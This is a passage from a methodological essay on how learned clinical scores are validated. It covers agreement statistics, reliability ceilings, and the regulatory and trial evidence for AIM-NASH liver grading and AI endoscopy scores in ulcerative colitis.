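For a knee score, the equivalent test would be to train one set of models on each hospital's grades and compare them on the same films. This would expose a grading habit that only one hospital has, but not an error that both share. The sepsis score may contain a shared error. Creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises when the kidneys fail, so a rise should affect the score most in patients whose level is already high. In the Massachusetts data, the correlation between changes in creatinine and changes in the score was 0.19 for patients who started between 1.2 and 2.0 mg/dL, and only 0.06 for those who started higher. Zhu and colleagues suggest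 that the score partly reflects treatment, because some of these patients were receiving kidney support that the 43 measurements do not record. If doctors in both systems treat failing kidneys similarly, models from Massachusetts and Georgia could give these patients similar scores and still underestimate how ill they are.

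## Testing agreement with clinicians

Most evaluations of a learned score start by comparing it with clinicians' grades. The researcher chooses a reference reading for each test image, measures how well clinicians agree with one another on the same images, and then measures how well the model agrees with the reference. Agreement figures from earlier studies are a poor substitute for measuring clinicians' agreement on the test images, because they vary widely. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which assesses a system for grading liver biopsies called AIM-NASH, lists earlier studies in which pathologists' agreement on fibrosis stage ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 on the same statistic. A model that scored 0.65 could appear better or worse than pathologists, depending on which study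 it was compared with.

### Choosing the reference reading

A single reader is the cheapest reference, but that reader's random error and personal habits then become part of the standard. Averaging several readers reduces both. If one reading has reliability ρ, the average of n independent readings has reliability

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.64, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.842, though any habits they share remain.

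In a consensus reading, the readers discuss the image until they agree, or a third reader breaks the tie between two others. The result is a whole grade, as the written scale requires, but it doesn't show how much the readers disagreed. If they discuss the image, the most senior reader's grading habits may also influence the result more than the others'.

Some specialists doubt that a pathologist's reading of liver tissue should be the standard. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, eight of 13 liver pathologists agreed that liver histology is an imperfect gold standard for evaluating fatty liver disease, and four disagreed.

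The reference also depends on what the readers could see. Many public collections of chest radiographs take their labels from written reports, which reflect the patient's history as well as the image. Others use labels from radiologists who saw only the image. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, obtained both kinds of label for the same 650 examinations at Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports and the reports without the images, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Radiologists also labelled 735 radiographs from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset in the same two ways.

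The researchers then used the AUC to test a wide range of existing models against each set of labels. A label being rarer does not in itself change the AUC, so a different result means that different images counted as positive. The two sets of labels agreed much better for some findings than for others, and switching between them changed both the models' scores and their ranking. For some findings, the model that ranked first under one set failed under the other. Two hospitals testing the same models on the same patients could therefore choose different models if they used different labels.

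Whether the reference reader should know the patient's history depends on the construct. Pneumonia is diagnosed partly from symptoms, so a report by someone who knew about the patient's fever may be closer to the construct than a label based on the image alone. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale uses only features of the film, so a reader without the patient's history is the better reference for it.

### Three statistics and what they miss

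Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two sets of grades with the disagreement expected by chance. Let o_ij be the share of images that the reader grades i and the model grades j. Let e_ij be the share expected if the two graded independently while each kept the same overall proportion of every grade. Each kind of disagreement has a weight w_ij, and

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij·o_ij / Σ w_ij·e_ij

Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Linear weights, |i − j|, count an error of two grades as twice as bad as an error of one, while quadratic weights, (i − j)², count it as four times as bad. The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. EMA cites a study in which two panels of three pathologists read the same 100 biopsies. Their kappa for fibrosis was 0.71 with linear weights and 0.82 with quadratic weights, and for inflammation it was 0.46 and 0.60.

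Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model and a reader differ by one grade on 20 of 100 knees and agree on the rest. Linearly weighted kappa is 0.875 if both use each grade from 0 to 4 equally often, but 0.60 if both use only grades 1 and 2, equally often.

Kappa can be the same whether a model's errors run in one direction or both. If a model grades ten of 50 grade 1 knees as grade 2, and ten of 50 grade 2 knees as grade 1, kappa is 0.60. If it instead grades 20 of the grade 1 knees as grade 2 and makes no other errors, kappa is still 0.60. But a trial that required grade 2 and relied on the model's grades would admit 20 ineligible patients in the second case, compared with ten in the first.

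The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between images:

ICC = σ²_image / (σ²_image + σ²_rater + σ²_error)

Here the model counts as one of the raters. The term σ²_rater is the variation between the raters' average levels, and σ²_error is the remaining variation. Unlike kappa, the ICC can use a continuous score such as 2.3 without rounding. Some researchers leave out σ²_rater, which turns the ICC from a measure of absolute agreement into one of consistency. Scoring every knee exactly one grade too high would then not lower a model's ICC.

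The ICC also rises with the spread of severity in the test set. If the raters have the same average level and σ²_error is 0.25, the ICC is 0.80 when σ²_image is 1.0, but only 0.50 when σ²_image is 0.25. A grading habit shared by the reader and the model can also raise the ICC, because its effect is counted as a real difference between images. If both give higher grades to knees with dense bone, the grades for those knees differ more from the rest, which can increase σ²_image.

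Limits of agreement express the disagreement in grades. The researcher subtracts the reference from the model's score for each image and reports the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95 per cent of them fall inside these limits if they are normally distributed, a poor approximation when both scores are whole grades. A mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 give limits of −1.1 and 1.3, so an apparent change of one grade in a patient could easily be a difference between methods.

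These limits reveal a constant offset, but they do not show whether the errors came from the model or the reader. If a reader's grades have a standard deviation of half a grade around the average for each image, even an ideal model would have limits of about ±1 grade against that reader. A single pair of limits also hides differences that change with severity, so researchers plot the differences against severity, as they would for two retrained models.

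### The reliability ceiling

Random error in the reference limits how well any model can correlate with it. Write the reference as S = M + e, where M is the average grade that all comparable readers would give the image, and e is the rest. The reliability ρ is the variance of M divided by the variance of S. If the model's output f is unrelated to e, then

corr(f, S) = corr(f, M)·√ρ

Since corr(f, M) cannot exceed 1, the highest expected correlation between model and reference is √ρ. For a reading with a reliability of 0.64, this maximum is 0.80. If the observed correlation is 0.76, dividing it by 0.80 gives an estimated correlation of 0.95 between the model and M. Psychologists call this division the correction for attenuation.

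Two individual readers would correlate at only 0.64, because both of their grades contain random error. A model that had learned M exactly would correlate at 0.80 with each of them. Any model that has learned the readers' average grade should agree with individual readers better than they agree with one another, even if that average reflects many shared habits. Developers sometimes report this result with pride.

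The calculation assumes that the model is perfectly repeatable. A network with fixed weights usually is, provided it receives the same file. EMA reports that the grades agreed perfectly when PathAI ran AIM-NASH five times. Agreement was 93 to 96 per cent, depending on the feature, when technicians rescanned the same slides on other days, and 85 to 91 per cent across three sites. If new scans reduce the model's reliability to ρ_f, the divisor becomes √(ρ·ρ_f). With ρ_f = 0.90, the corrected value in the example rises from 0.95 to 1.00.

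Corrected values are also sensitive to errors in ρ. If the reliability could be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.76 corrects to anything from 0.88 to 1.07, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Uncertainty this large is realistic. In two similarly designed studies, pathologists read each liver biopsy both on glass and on a screen. The average kappa between a pathologist's two readings of inflammation was 0.76 in one study and 0.44 in the other.

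A more serious failure occurs when the model has learned the errors of the readers who supply the reference. Suppose one reader's grades have a variance of 1.00, of which 0.64 comes from M, 0.20 from personal habits such as counting doubtful spurs, and 0.16 from wavering between grades. Comparing this reader with colleagues gives a reliability of 0.64, because the colleagues do not share the habits. That would suggest a ceiling of √0.64, or 0.80, on a model's correlation with the reader. But a network trained on this reader's grades learns the habits along with M, so its correlation with the reader can reach √0.84, or 0.92.

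The correction would not reveal a noisier network of the same kind. If the network reproduced M and the habits in the same proportions as the reader does, with enough added noise to lower the correlation to 0.76, the correction would again give 0.95, even though the network's true correlation with M would be 0.72.

Using reference readers who did not grade the training images removes this problem for personal habits, but not for habits that all readers share, because those are part of M. When readers share habits, 0.95 correctly estimates how well the model reproduces their average grade, but it may be far from the model's correlation with severity.

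### Agreement gained from outside the scale

Agreement can improve because a model uses information that the scale does not include. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a network on 3,464 knee radiographs to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grades that radiologists had recorded (*Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning*, 2020). They then fed the network's probabilities for the five grades into a small second network, along with the patient's age, sex, body mass index and history of diabetes and high blood pressure.

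The table gives the AUC for separating each grade from all the others in 516 test radiographs.

| Grade | Image only | Image and patient information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The gains for grades 0, 1 and 2 were statistically significant, and Kim's group presents them as an improvement in diagnosing early osteoarthritis. But the scale has no item for age or diabetes, so someone could grade the film perfectly without knowing either.

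The radiologists may have known the patients' histories and let them influence doubtful cases. Patient information would then help the model predict the radiologists' habits. Alternatively, the image network may have failed to detect spurs that the radiologists saw, and age helped to predict them. This is also plausible, because the network received images of only 320 by 256 pixels and did poorly on grade 2. Under either explanation, the gain should disappear at grades 3 and 4, where the damage is obvious.

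New grades from radiologists without access to the histories would help distinguish between the explanations. A gain that came from the readers' knowledge should shrink against the new grades, while one that came from missed spurs should remain. Fytas's group has since made this kind of comparison for chest radiographs and found that the source of the labels changed the results.

Adding patient information makes the score less useful as a measure of the joint. Two identical X-rays can receive different scores because one patient is older, and a knee that stays the same can appear to deteriorate as the patient ages. Researchers also could not use the score to study whether obesity damages the knee, because body mass index is one of its inputs.

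### How much agreement implies about the construct

If a model correlates 0.85 with the clinical score, and the score correlates 0.70 with the construct, the model's correlation with the construct could fall anywhere in a wide range. The two figures don't establish that the model measures the construct fairly well.

To derive the range, rescale the model's output f, the clinical score S and the true severity T so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Let a be the correlation between f and S, and b the correlation between S and T. Each of the other two variables then splits into a part that follows the score and a part that does not:

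f = aS + √(1 − a²)·U

T = bS + √(1 − b²)·V

U and V have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with S. U is what the model's output contains beyond the score, and V is the severity that the score misses. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

corr(f, T) = ab + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·corr(U, V)

The last correlation can take any value from −1 to 1. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.70, the product ab is 0.595 and the product of the square roots is 0.376, so the model's correlation with the construct can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.97.

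Comparing the model with clinicians cannot narrow this range, because V is defined as the part of severity that the clinicians' grades miss. A model near the top of the range would differ from the grades mostly where the clinicians had missed damage. A model near the bottom would give its lowest scores within each grade to the most damaged knees, perhaps because those knees came from a clinic with a different scanner. If the differences were unrelated to severity, the model's correlation with severity would be about 0.60, lower than the clinical score's 0.70.

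Higher agreement narrows the range slowly. If the model correlated 0.95 with the score, its correlation with the construct could still lie anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89. With perfect agreement, it would be exactly 0.70, the same as the score's, so the model could not be a better measure than the score. With a weaker clinical score, even the sign of the model's correlation with the construct becomes uncertain. If the score correlated only 0.50 with the construct, a model that correlated 0.85 with the score could correlate −0.03 with the construct.

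Knowing the reference's reliability narrows the range a little. Suppose the reference is the average of three readers, with a reliability of 0.842, and its random error is unrelated to both the model and the severity. Dividing the correlations of 0.85 and 0.70 by √0.842 gives 0.93 and 0.76, and the formula then gives a range of 0.46 to 0.95. This calculation fails if the model has learned the readers' personal habits, for the same reason that the correction for attenuation fails.

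### AIM-NASH

AIM-NASH is the best-documented case of regulators judging a learned score by its agreement with clinicians. PathAI designed it to stage fibrosis and to grade fat, inflammation and ballooning, the three components of the non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) Activity Score.

The system first uses networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, scar or other tissue. They were trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Other networks then produce grades from the type and position of the labelled regions. PathAI trained these on grades from ten liver pathologists, using 1,530 slides for the activity grades and 1,292 for fibrosis.

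During training, each of the ten pathologists has a set of bias parameters, which the network adds to its own estimate to predict that person's grade. In use, the system drops these parameters and reports only the estimate, which EMA's opinion calls unbiased. This removes differences between the pathologists, such as one's tendency to stage fibrosis higher than the rest, but not a habit that all ten share, because comparing their grades would not reveal it.

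PathAI tested the algorithm alone on 607 biopsies. The main study tested it together with a reviewing pathologist on 1,501 biopsies from trials of obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. Panels of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties, supplied the reference scores. Eight pathologists also read the slides without the algorithm, with at least three reading each biopsy. Six expert liver pathologists reviewed the algorithm's output, producing one final assisted reading per biopsy.

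The main question was whether assisted readings agreed with the panel about as well as individual pathologists did. The measure of agreement was linearly weighted kappa, and AIM-NASH passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in kappa lay entirely above −0.1. The table gives the kappas for agreement with the panel.

| Feature | Algorithm alone | Individual readers, same study | Assisted reading | Individual readers, main study | Difference in main study (95% interval) |
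|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features and did better than individual readers on inflammation and ballooning. The ballooning result is more convincing because it appeared in both studies. Averaging should also help most with ballooning. In a separate test on small sections of slides, all three pathologists saw ballooned cells in only 55 per cent of the sections where at least one of them did. A system trained on ten people's grades avoids much of this individual variation, so it can agree with a panel better than an individual reader does without recognising ballooning any better than the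 panel.

The advantage on inflammation arose differently, because the individual readers' kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.30 between the two studies while the system's stayed almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. When EMA asked about this, PathAI pointed to the larger and more varied sample. It added that on fibrosis the system's agreement with the panel had risen between the studies while the readers' agreement had hardly changed. EMA accepted the answer, but the fibrosis figures do not explain why the readers did worse on inflammation.

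The overall kappas also did not reveal a shift in the fibrosis stages. They were similar for assisted and individual readings (0.653 and 0.645), but EMA asked for the agreement in each direction and found that AIM-NASH was 9.3 percentage points better than individual readers at identifying stage 2 or 3 and 8.6 points worse at excluding it. The system therefore places more patients in these stages, which many trials require for entry. EMA considered it debatable whether this was chance or a systematic property of the system. For separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the interval for the difference in kappa was −0.129 to 0.036, so this secondary comparison did not meet the −0.1 margin.

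EMA also questioned whether individual readers were the right comparison, because in a trial AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined the individual readings of each biopsy into a second panel grade. This second grade agreed slightly better with the reference panel than the assisted readings did, but the difference was within the margin of 0.1.

The choice of pathologists may have raised all of these figures. The ten who graded the training slides and the eight individual readers all belonged to PathAI's pool of contract pathologists. PathAI chose the panel members partly based on the results of their earlier work for the company. Any grading habits common in this group would be present in both the system and the reference.

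### What the regulators accepted

In an opinion adopted in February 2025, EMA's committee for human medicines accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist, both for enrolling patients in phase 2 and phase 3 trials and for assessing biopsy-based outcomes in those trials. Although the opinion describes the output as a "disease activity biomarker", the main evidence was repeatability and agreement with panels. Of the three claims that agreement might support, EMA therefore accepted mainly that the system reproduces the clinical score. The agreed use does not include judging progression to cirrhosis as a final trial endpoint.

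The opinion covers only the locked version of the system, used with slides scanned on the Aperio AT2. Major changes may require a new qualification. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is good enough to grade, look for other disease, and accept or reject each of the three activity grades and the fibrosis stage.

Under the workflow that EMA describes, a pathologist accepts the system's grade even if their own would have differed by one point. They can reject it only if the difference is two points, and the slide then goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's grades are final. PathAI intended the rule to limit individual bias, and rejections have so far been very rare.

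But a one-point difference can decide whether a patient may enter a trial or whether the drug succeeds. Ballooning has only three grades, and the pathologist can overrule the system only when one gives the lowest grade and the other gives the highest. The EMA recognised that trials might end up relying mainly on AIM-NASH's grades. It advised drug companies to check whether the estimated drug effect changes when they use the system's grades instead of human readings for slides on which the pathologist overruled it.

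In December 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified through its programme for drug development tools. According to the FDA (2025), validation studies showed that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. This claim also concerns reproducing the clinical score, and it is more modest than EMA's finding of superiority on two features. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation and requires them to review the whole slide image and the system's output before accepting or rejecting its scores.

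AIM-NASH can also produce continuous scores, and PathAI's researchers have made stronger claims for these. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that they correlated with pathologists' average grades and predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis survived without progression. However, EMA's agreed use lists only the activity grades and the fibrosis stage, and the FDA's announcement describes scores on the NASH Clinical Research Network scale without mentioning continuous ones. A company therefore could not rely on either decision to use a change in fibrosis from 2.8 to 2.3 as evidence that its drug works.

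## Testing the score against evidence other than clinicians' grades

To learn what a half-point fall in a continuous score such as AIM-NASH's means, researchers need evidence that does not come from grading the image, such as a laboratory test, a later event or the effect of a drug. Agreement with clinicians is not enough, because their grades miss part of the disease. Ulcerative colitis drug trials are well suited to this kind of testing because researchers assign treatment at random and film the bowel before and after it. In many trials, they also collect stool samples, biopsies and reports of symptoms.

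### The worst spot and the whole colon

The Mayo Endoscopic Subscore reflects only the most severe activity in the video (*Automatic Estimation of Ulcerative Colitis Severity from Endoscopy Videos*, 2021), so it does not depend on how much of the bowel is inflamed.

In *Using Computer Vision to Improve Endoscopic Disease Quantification in Therapeutic Clinical Trials*, Stidham, Cai and colleagues (2023) developed software that maps Mayo grades along the colon and combines them into one number, the Cumulative Disease Score.

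A simplified example shows how far the total and the subscore can diverge. If the colon is divided into ten stretches and their grades are added up, a patient with grade 3 everywhere has a total of 30. If treatment leaves one stretch at grade 3 and brings the other nine down to grade 1, the total falls to 12, but the subscore is still 3. In a second patient, only one stretch is inflamed, and it improves from grade 3 to grade 1. The subscore and the total both fall by two points. The subscore therefore improves only in the second patient, even though the total falls nine times as far in the first.

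Johnson & Johnson is developing ARGES, which Chaitanya, Damasceno and colleagues (2024), all employees of the company's research arm, Janssen, describe in *Arges*. They first trained a network on 61 million video frames without grades, then trained a smaller network to predict a video's Mayo subscore from the first network's output for its frames. In a trial they had not used for training, the weighted kappa was 0.66 between the model and a reader, compared with 0.71 between two readers. A version described in *ARGES-CMES* (2024) produces a continuous score from 0 to 3. It was trained to predict the average of two grades, one from the local doctor and one from a central reader who sees only the video.

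### Correlation with other measures of the disease

Colitis researchers have several measures that do not use the video. Doctors can measure calprotectin, a protein from white blood cells, in stool and C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, in blood. Pathologists can grade inflammation in biopsies. Gutierrez Becker, Fraessle and Yao (2024), in *Ulcerative Colitis Severity Classification and Localised Extent (UC-SCALE)*, trained and tested a network on 4,326 videos from trials of the drug etrolizumab. The network grades each readable frame and locates it in the colon. Its output correlated with the laboratory measures, patients' symptoms, physicians' assessments and biopsy scores, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.55.

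The paper calls these correlations high, although they correspond to only 16 to 30 per cent shared variance. They may still be as high as anyone could expect, because calprotectin varies for reasons unrelated to the video and symptoms depend on more than inflammation. It would be better to compare them with the correlations for the reader's own grade. If the reader's grade correlated 0.40 with calprotectin and the network's score correlated 0.50 in the same patients, the evidence for the network's score would be stronger, as in the Volpara comparison for breast density.

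The choice of comparison measure also favours one construct over another. gutsandgrowth's *Calprotectin correlates with disease extent and mucosal healing in ulcerative colitis* (2026), a blog summary of a study of 254 patients, gives calprotectin levels of 440 mg/kg when the disease affected only the rectum, 840 when it affected the left side of the colon and 1,690 when it affected the whole colon. Among patients with a Mayo subscore of 0 or 1, the levels were 24, 40 and 85, in the same order. A score that adds up inflammation along the bowel should therefore correlate with calprotectin better than the subscore does, even if both grade each spot equally well. That stronger correlation would support the score as a measure of total inflammation. But if severity is defined by the worst ulcer, the correlation would partly reflect the extent of the disease, which the score ought to ignore.

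Evidence is also no longer independent if developers used it to train the score. The red density system calculates disease activity from the redness and pattern of pixels in endoscopic images. According to the review *Artificial intelligence‐assisted endoscopy changes the definition of mucosal healing in ulcerative colitis*, its score correlated 0.74 with a biopsy index and 0.76 with the Mayo subscore. But the developers had refined the algorithm to raise its correlation with biopsy and endoscopic findings. The correlation with the biopsy index shows that pixels can predict what a pathologist finds, but it is weaker evidence that the score measures disease activity than the same correlation would be for a score trained only on endoscopists' grades.

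### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell whether two scores correlate because they measure the same thing or because they measure in the same way. They treated every test as a combination of the trait it should measure and the method it uses. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. On this view, the correlation between a learned score and a reader's grade of the same video is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

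To separate trait from method, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. In an invented example, two networks score the same endoscopy videos, one for active inflammation and the other for permanent scarring, and a pathologist scores both conditions on biopsies. The two conditions are unrelated in these patients, but both networks give higher scores when they detect fewer blood vessels. A blurred video hides the vessels, so blur raises both scores.

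| | Inflammation, video | Scarring, video | Inflammation, biopsy | Scarring, biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation, video | – | | | |
| Scarring, video | 0.64 | – | | |
| Inflammation, biopsy | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | |
| Scarring, biopsy | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.09 | – |

These numbers come from a simple model in which every variable has variance 1. Each video score is 0.5 times the condition plus 0.8 times the blur, plus random error. Each biopsy score is 0.8 times the condition plus 0.3 times the effect of the laboratory's slide preparation, plus random error. The blur alone makes the two video scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A video score and a biopsy score for the same condition correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

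Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measurements of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero, and 0.40 satisfies this. Second, that correlation should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are zero here. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The video scores fail this requirement because 0.40 is less than 0.64, and someone with only those two scores might conclude that inflammation and scarring usually occur together. Fourth, the traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them, which takes at least three traits to check.

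Campbell and Fiske found that published data often failed these requirements. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Later psychologists fitted statistical models to estimate how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which extends the 1959 framework, notes that these models often fail to converge and that researchers disagree about how to specify them.

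A table comparing traits across methods could be built from real data for colitis. Chaitanya's group trained separate models for bleeding, erosions and the pattern of blood vessels, which could serve as three traits. Blur in the videos affects readers as well as models, so readers' grades of the same videos would not be a fully separate method, and the table would also need biopsies. All three models take their input from the same first network, whose errors could make their scores correlate.

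The table covers one form of discriminant evidence, weak correlation between different traits. A researcher should also check that, among patients of equal severity, the score is unrelated to nuisance variables such as the camera model or the length of the video. A correlation near zero is weak evidence of this if the nuisance variable hardly varies in the sample or is measured poorly. Bowel cleanliness is hard to use as a nuisance variable in colitis because active disease leaves blood and mucus in the bowel.

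### Adding information about later outcomes

A learned score that predicts relapse or surgery may do so only because it reproduces a grade that already predicts them. A researcher can test this by fitting three models to the outcome: one with the clinical score, one with the learned score, and one with both. If the model with both predicts better than the model with one score alone, the other score adds information. Studies often report only whether the learned score adds information to the clinical score.

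| Learned score adds? | Clinical score adds? | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The learned score contains everything in the grade that predicts the outcome, and more |
| No | Yes | The network has lost predictive information that the reader had, perhaps from fine detail or the patient's history |
| Yes | Yes | Each score contains something the other lacks, which may only mean that their random errors differ |
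| No | No | Either score can replace the other, or the study is too small to separate them. If neither predicts the outcome alone, the outcome is no use as a test |

A network that had learned only the readers' average grade would also produce the first result, because an individual reader's random error doesn't help predict what later happens to the patient if the reader saw only the image. The result therefore doesn't prove that the network has found signs of disease that readers miss.

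Two scores can also each add information to the other while measuring the same construct. Suppose true severity has a variance of 1 and the outcome depends only on severity. A reader's grade equals severity plus independent error with a variance of 0.5, and the learned score equals severity plus independent error with a variance of 0.25. The grade alone accounts for 67 per cent of the variance in severity, the learned score alone for 80 per cent, and the two together for 86 per cent. The average of ten readers' grades accounts for 95 per cent alone and 96 per cent with the learned score, so averaging reduces the learned score's contribution from 19 percentage points to less than one.

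Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison using the average of several readers' grades. If the learned score still improves prediction, it contains predictive information missing from the readers' shared judgement. That information could reflect unrecognised disease, but it could also reflect the patient's age or which hospital treated them. Including age, sex and hospital in all three models would rule out those other explanations.

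Surgery is a poor choice of outcome if surgeons consult the clinical score before they operate, because the score may then influence who has surgery. Death and relapse are less open to this problem, though treatment affects both.

### Response to treatment

A randomised trial offers evidence that a correlation cannot. Because patients are assigned to the drug or placebo at random, the two groups should differ at the end only in what the drug has changed. A score that depends entirely on the make of camera would differ between them only by chance.

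Stidham's group applied the Cumulative Disease Score to videos from UNIFI, a trial of ustekinumab in moderate to severe colitis. Five of the paper's 14 authors worked at Janssen, which makes ustekinumab and sponsored the trial. Among 748 patients in the first phase, the average score at week 8 was 141.9 with ustekinumab and 184.3 with placebo. Among 348 patients in the maintenance phase, the averages at week 44 were 78.2 and 151.5. The difference between drug and placebo was larger in patients who began with more severe disease, but these patients also had more room to improve.

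The researchers then compared standardised effects using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Hedges' g was 0.743 for the Cumulative Disease Score and 0.460 for the Mayo subscore. The researchers estimated that a trial using the new score would need 50 per cent fewer participants, and they reported similar performance in a second trial, JAK-UC.

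For a comparison of two means, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / g²

With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a real effect), z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so n is about 15.7/g². For the effects in UNIFI, that is about 74 patients per group with the Mayo subscore and 28 with the Cumulative Disease Score, a reduction of 62 per cent. The paper's figure of 50 per cent must therefore come from a different calculation.

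The most recent result for ARGES came from ANTHEM-UC, a phase 2b trial that compared icotrokinra with placebo in 252 patients. *AI score may boost UC trial efficiency* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) covers the result, which was presented at a conference in May 2026. The presentation's authors all work for Johnson & Johnson, which is developing both the drug and the score. The company trained and validated this version on 7,672 videos from 3,164 patients in six other trials. One network describes the images, a second identifies the lower segments of the colon, and a third produces continuous scores intended to match the average of expert readers' scores. The distal colon score is a single number for the lower part of the colon, and the segment average is the average of separate scores for the descending colon, sigmoid colon and rectum.

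The researchers compared changes from the start of the trial to week 12 and estimated how many patients a trial would need for 80 per cent power. Because the required number of patients, n, is proportional to 1/g², where g is the standardised effect, a 47 per cent reduction in n implies an effect 1/√0.53, or 1.37, times as large. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for all four comparisons.

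| Dose | ARGES score | Patients per group: Mayo, ARGES | Reduction | Increase in standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | Distal colon | 64, 34 | 47% | 37% |
| 200 mg | Segment average | 64, 45 | 30% | 19% |
| 400 mg | Distal colon | 60, 39 | 35% | 24% |
| 400 mg | Segment average | 60, 48 | 20% | 12% |

The headline figure is the largest of the four, all from one fairly small trial. Even if the trial had split its patients into only three groups of 84, a standardised effect of 0.50 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. The ratio between two scores from the same videos is probably more stable, because chance differences between the groups affect both scores.

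The saving also applies only to trials that compare average scores. Many of the trials that drug approval depends on instead count how many patients cross a threshold for remission or response. Pooya Mobadersany, who co-wrote the study, told GI & Hepatology News that the findings do not change what those trials require.

### Why the standardised effect might be larger

One explanation for the 47 per cent reduction in required sample size is that the learned score has less random error. Random error widens the spread of changes within each group but does not change the average difference between groups. Removing all of it would multiply the required sample size by ρ_D, the reliability of the change in a patient's score. Less error could therefore explain the whole reduction only if ρ_D for the Mayo subscore were 0.53 or lower.

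A value that low is possible, because change scores are less reliable than single readings. If each reading has reliability ρ, and patients' scores at the two visits correlate at r within a treatment group, then

ρ_D = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If ρ is roughly 0.71, the kappa between ARGES's two human readers, then r = 0.40 gives a ρ_D of 0.52, and a score with no error would reduce the sample size by 48 per cent. With r = 0.20, the greatest possible reduction is 36 per cent. ARGES has some error, so reader disagreement probably explains only part of its best result. For reader disagreement alone to explain the Cumulative Disease Score's effect in UNIFI, ρ_D would have to be 0.38 or less, which is harder to believe.

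A continuous score also avoids rounding. If a patient's ulcers shrink but remain, two readers may both give grade 3 at both visits. The readers agree perfectly, so kappa does not reflect the improvement lost to rounding. Avoiding this loss could explain some of the gain that reader error cannot.

Wider coverage is another possible explanation, because averaging over more of the bowel reduces the influence of a single unusual spot and captures improvement away from the worst area. The two ARGES trials give conflicting evidence. In QUASAR, a trial of Johnson & Johnson's drug guselkumab, *ARGES-CMES* reports that the segment average reduced the estimated sample size by 60 per cent, while one score for the whole colon reduced it by 24 per cent. In ANTHEM-UC, the segment average did worse than the single score for the distal colon at both doses. This may be because endoscopists marked the segments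 in QUASAR, whereas the later version uses a network that may place some frames in the wrong segment. Chance could also explain the reversal.

Researchers could test the effect of coverage without a network. In *How disease extent can be included in the endoscopic activity index*, Bálint, Farkas and colleagues (2018) added up readers' Mayo grades over five segments of the colon in 104 patients. If readers graded trial videos this way and obtained the same standardised effect as the Cumulative Disease Score, wider coverage would be enough to explain the score's advantage. Any remaining advantage would have to come from how the network grades each spot.

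The learned score may also respond to a different construct. A drug that stops diarrhoea and bleeding could leave the bowel cleaner and the video clearer. A network that gives lower scores to clear videos would show a large treatment effect for the wrong reason. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the drug itself would have made the videos clearer.

Other measures from UNIFI show why a large response is poor evidence about the construct. *Responsiveness of different disease activity indices in moderate-to-severe ulcerative colitis* (2024) estimated the probability that a treated patient's score changed more than a placebo patient's. This was 0.76 for the endoscopic subscore, 0.74 for stool frequency and 0.78 for a quality-of-life questionnaire. Nobody would conclude that the questionnaire measures the lining of the bowel better than endoscopy does. (If the changes were normally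 distributed, 0.76 would correspond to a standardised effect of about 1.0, more than twice the 0.460 that Stidham's group obtained for the subscore. Effects from separate analyses are evidently not comparable, even within one trial.)

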